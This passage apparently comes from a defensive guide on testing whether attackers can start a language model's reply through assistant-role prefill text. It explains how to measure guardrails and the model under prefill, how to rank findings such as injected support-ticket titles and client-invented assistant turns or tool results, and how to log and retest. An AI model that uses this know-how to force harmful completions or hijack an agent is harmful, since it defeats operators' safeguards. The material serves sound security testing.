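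A good overall score can hide a weak layer. If the classifier blocks 190 of the 200 requests, only ten reach the model. Even if the model refuses all ten, the upper bound on its own failure rate after the prefill is still 26%. The operator should therefore repeat the run with the classifier logging its verdicts without blocking, so that the model receives all 200 requests. Comparing the two runs request by request also shows whether the model tends to answer the requests that the classifier misses. NIST lists this as a known weakness of detection systems, whose failures may be correlated with those of the model they monitor.

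#### Comparing the two conditions

Because both runs use the same requests, the useful evidence is in the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose the stack answers 2 of 200 requests harmfully without the prefill and 14 with it. One request fails in both runs, one fails only without the prefill, and 13 fail only with it. If the prefill made no difference, each of the 14 changed outcomes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least 13 going the same way is then

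2 × (14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.2%,

so the prefill almost certainly made the difference, even though 14 failures in 200 may not look like many.

Testing for over-refusal usually requires a larger sample, because the operator is looking for a small change in a rate that is already above zero. An operator would need about 1,050 harmless requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8% at the 5% significance level, if the two sets were separate. Using the same requests in both conditions normally reduces that number. Harmless requests are easy to collect. The company's past tickets are a better guide to everyday refusals than prompts written to sound alarming, though the operator would have to remove personal details first.

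The record should give the benchmark's version, the judge, all the settings and the outcome of every request, including which safeguard stopped it.

### Step 6: rank what the tests found

How urgent a result is depends mainly on who can write the span and what the system can do with the answer, so the same result can be trivial in one system and urgent in another.

An application that builds every message itself gives outsiders only the fields it chooses to insert. A proxy that forwards the client's messages unchanged gives them nearly everything:

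| Part of the sequence | Application that builds every message | Proxy that forwards the client's messages |
|---|---|---|
| System text | Operator | Client, unless the proxy replaces it |
| Earlier turns | Customer's stored messages and the model's stored answers | Client, who can invent the model's answers |
| Latest user message | Customer | Client |
| Tool results | Whoever controls the source | Client, who can invent results |
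| Reasoning field | Model | Client, if the API accepts it |
| Trailing assistant text | Operator, if the opening is fixed | Client, if the API accepts it |

If both systems use a server that continues the marker, the operator of the first has little to fix but should record the result in case a later version of the application starts inserting outside text. In the second, any client can choose how the answer begins, so the operator should deal with that before the others.

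The ranking depends on who can reach the model and what it can do, as well as on the architecture. A forwarding proxy that five engineers use to reach a model without tools may be a minor finding. The support-ticket agent may rank higher, even though it builds its own messages, because anyone who can send an email can write part of its reply.

How much that matters depends on what the agent can do. A manipulated title that would only mislead someone reading a summary could cost money if the agent can issue refunds. Text from a third party is often worse than text from a customer, because it harms someone other than its author and the operator has no account to suspend.

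OWASP's recent guidance supports ranking by what a system can do. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of its latest Top 10 list of risks to language-model applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, argues for "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and controlling what a system can access, decide and do. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in the same announcement that expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency, which ranks third on the list. NIST likewise suggests designing a system on the assumption that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it.

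The example company would rank the title in emailed tickets first if the agent can issue refunds. The raw completion endpoint would come second because everyone on the network can write the whole sequence, although they are all staff. Help articles would come third and the fixed JSON text last. If step 5 showed that the model refuses just as reliably after a prefill, the company could treat the ticket title as less urgent, but it should keep the finding open because a new model may behave differently.

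For each finding, the operator should record the route, the span of text, who can write to it, the worst action available, the test results and the person who has to fix or accept the risk.

### Step 7: decide when to repeat the checks and what to log

Each result applies to one combination of model, server, template and framework. Changing any of them can make the result wrong, but most changes don't require repeating the whole procedure.

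| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Server upgrade or new startup option | Marker test, with all its variations |
| New model, including a new fallback | Marker test and whole-stack measurement |
| New chat template | Captures, coverage table, marker test and whole-stack measurement |
| Framework upgrade, or a repair for a prefill error | Captures, coverage table and marker test |
| New guardrail version or setting | Blocked-topic test and whole-stack measurement |
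| New tool, data source or form field | Captures, coverage table and ranking |

The framework repair can change which message a guardrail checks, and it is easy to overlook because its purpose is to make an error go away.

A hosted provider can also change its API when the operator has released nothing new. A scheduled marker test uses only a few tokens and would reveal a change in how the API treats the last message. NIST recommends continuous evaluation after deployment because an assessment measures a system at one moment.

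For logging, OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the date, time, user, inputs, outputs and system behaviour, so that an operator can reconstruct an incident. Whether such a log reveals a prefill depends on what "inputs" means. A log of what the customer typed would omit the fixed opening, the help articles and anything the framework added. The operator should therefore also log:

- the final message list or token sequence, with the point where the model's own text begins
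- the model and provider that actually served the request, and the versions of the template and framework
- any fields that ask the server to continue a message
- the text that each safeguard received, its verdict and the action it took

Stored full text may contain personal data, so the operator needs access controls and a short retention period. On high-traffic routes, storing a keyed hash and the length of each span takes less space and still lets the operator check whether a supposedly fixed opening has changed.

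On a route that never uses prefills, any request that ends with an assistant message should trigger an alert, because it means that the software has changed or someone is testing the system.

### Where OWASP and NIST guidance covers assistant-role text

Most of the procedure fits existing guidance, but neither organisation's categories match a prefill exactly.

NIST's report describes a similar attack, "prefix injection", which instructs a model to begin with an affirmative phrase. Its section on direct prompting attacks doesn't discuss a caller who writes that opening as assistant-role text, although a diagram elsewhere in the report shows assistant turns in the model's context. The report describes classifiers that read user input, model output or both, and an operator who followed that division literally could miss the prefill.

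The report notes that callers differ in how much control they have over generation, for example through temperature (how random the model's choices are) and logit bias (which makes particular tokens more or less likely). It suggests limiting the parameters that users can set. The report doesn't mention fields that let the caller start the answer, but the same advice should cover them because they give more direct control than temperature or logit bias.

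NIST is also preparing overlays, which are sets of security controls for particular uses of AI, based on its general catalogue, SP 800-53. The project, called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* since 20 October 2026, has proposed overlays for uses that include language-model assistants and agents. By that date, NIST had published a detailed outline only for predictive AI, so operators can't yet check this procedure against an assistant or agent overlay.

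Operators can also use OWASP's current Top 10 for language-model applications, published on 3 August (OWASP, 2026). None of the ten category names listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* refers to assistant messages. A prefill finding would fit best under prompt injection, or under excessive agency if the main danger is what the system can do.

OWASP (2025) highlights behaviour hijacking and tool misuse in its separate list for agents. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a vendor's guide, explains that the first list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agent list applies once the model has tools, memory and effects outside the application. The support-ticket agent falls under the agent list once it can issue refunds.

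OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* attributes prompt injection to models processing instructions and data together without a clear separation. A title that a customer types fits that description when it is placed inside the model's reply. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has one test for prompt injection, which suits the customer's title, and another for indirect prompt injection, which suits text from a third party's document. OWASP's older *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* recommends treating the model as an untrusted user when testing trust boundaries, which supports testing what the agent's tools will accept as well as what the agent writes.

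The most practical document for an audit report is probably OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. Version 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters, including input validation, output control, agents and logging. There are three levels of assurance, and OWASP recommends at least the second for most production systems. No chapter is devoted to conversation roles, so an operator would have to file the coverage table under input validation and the answer checks under output control. OWASP recommends citing each requirement's number with the version of the standard, because numbers may change between versions.
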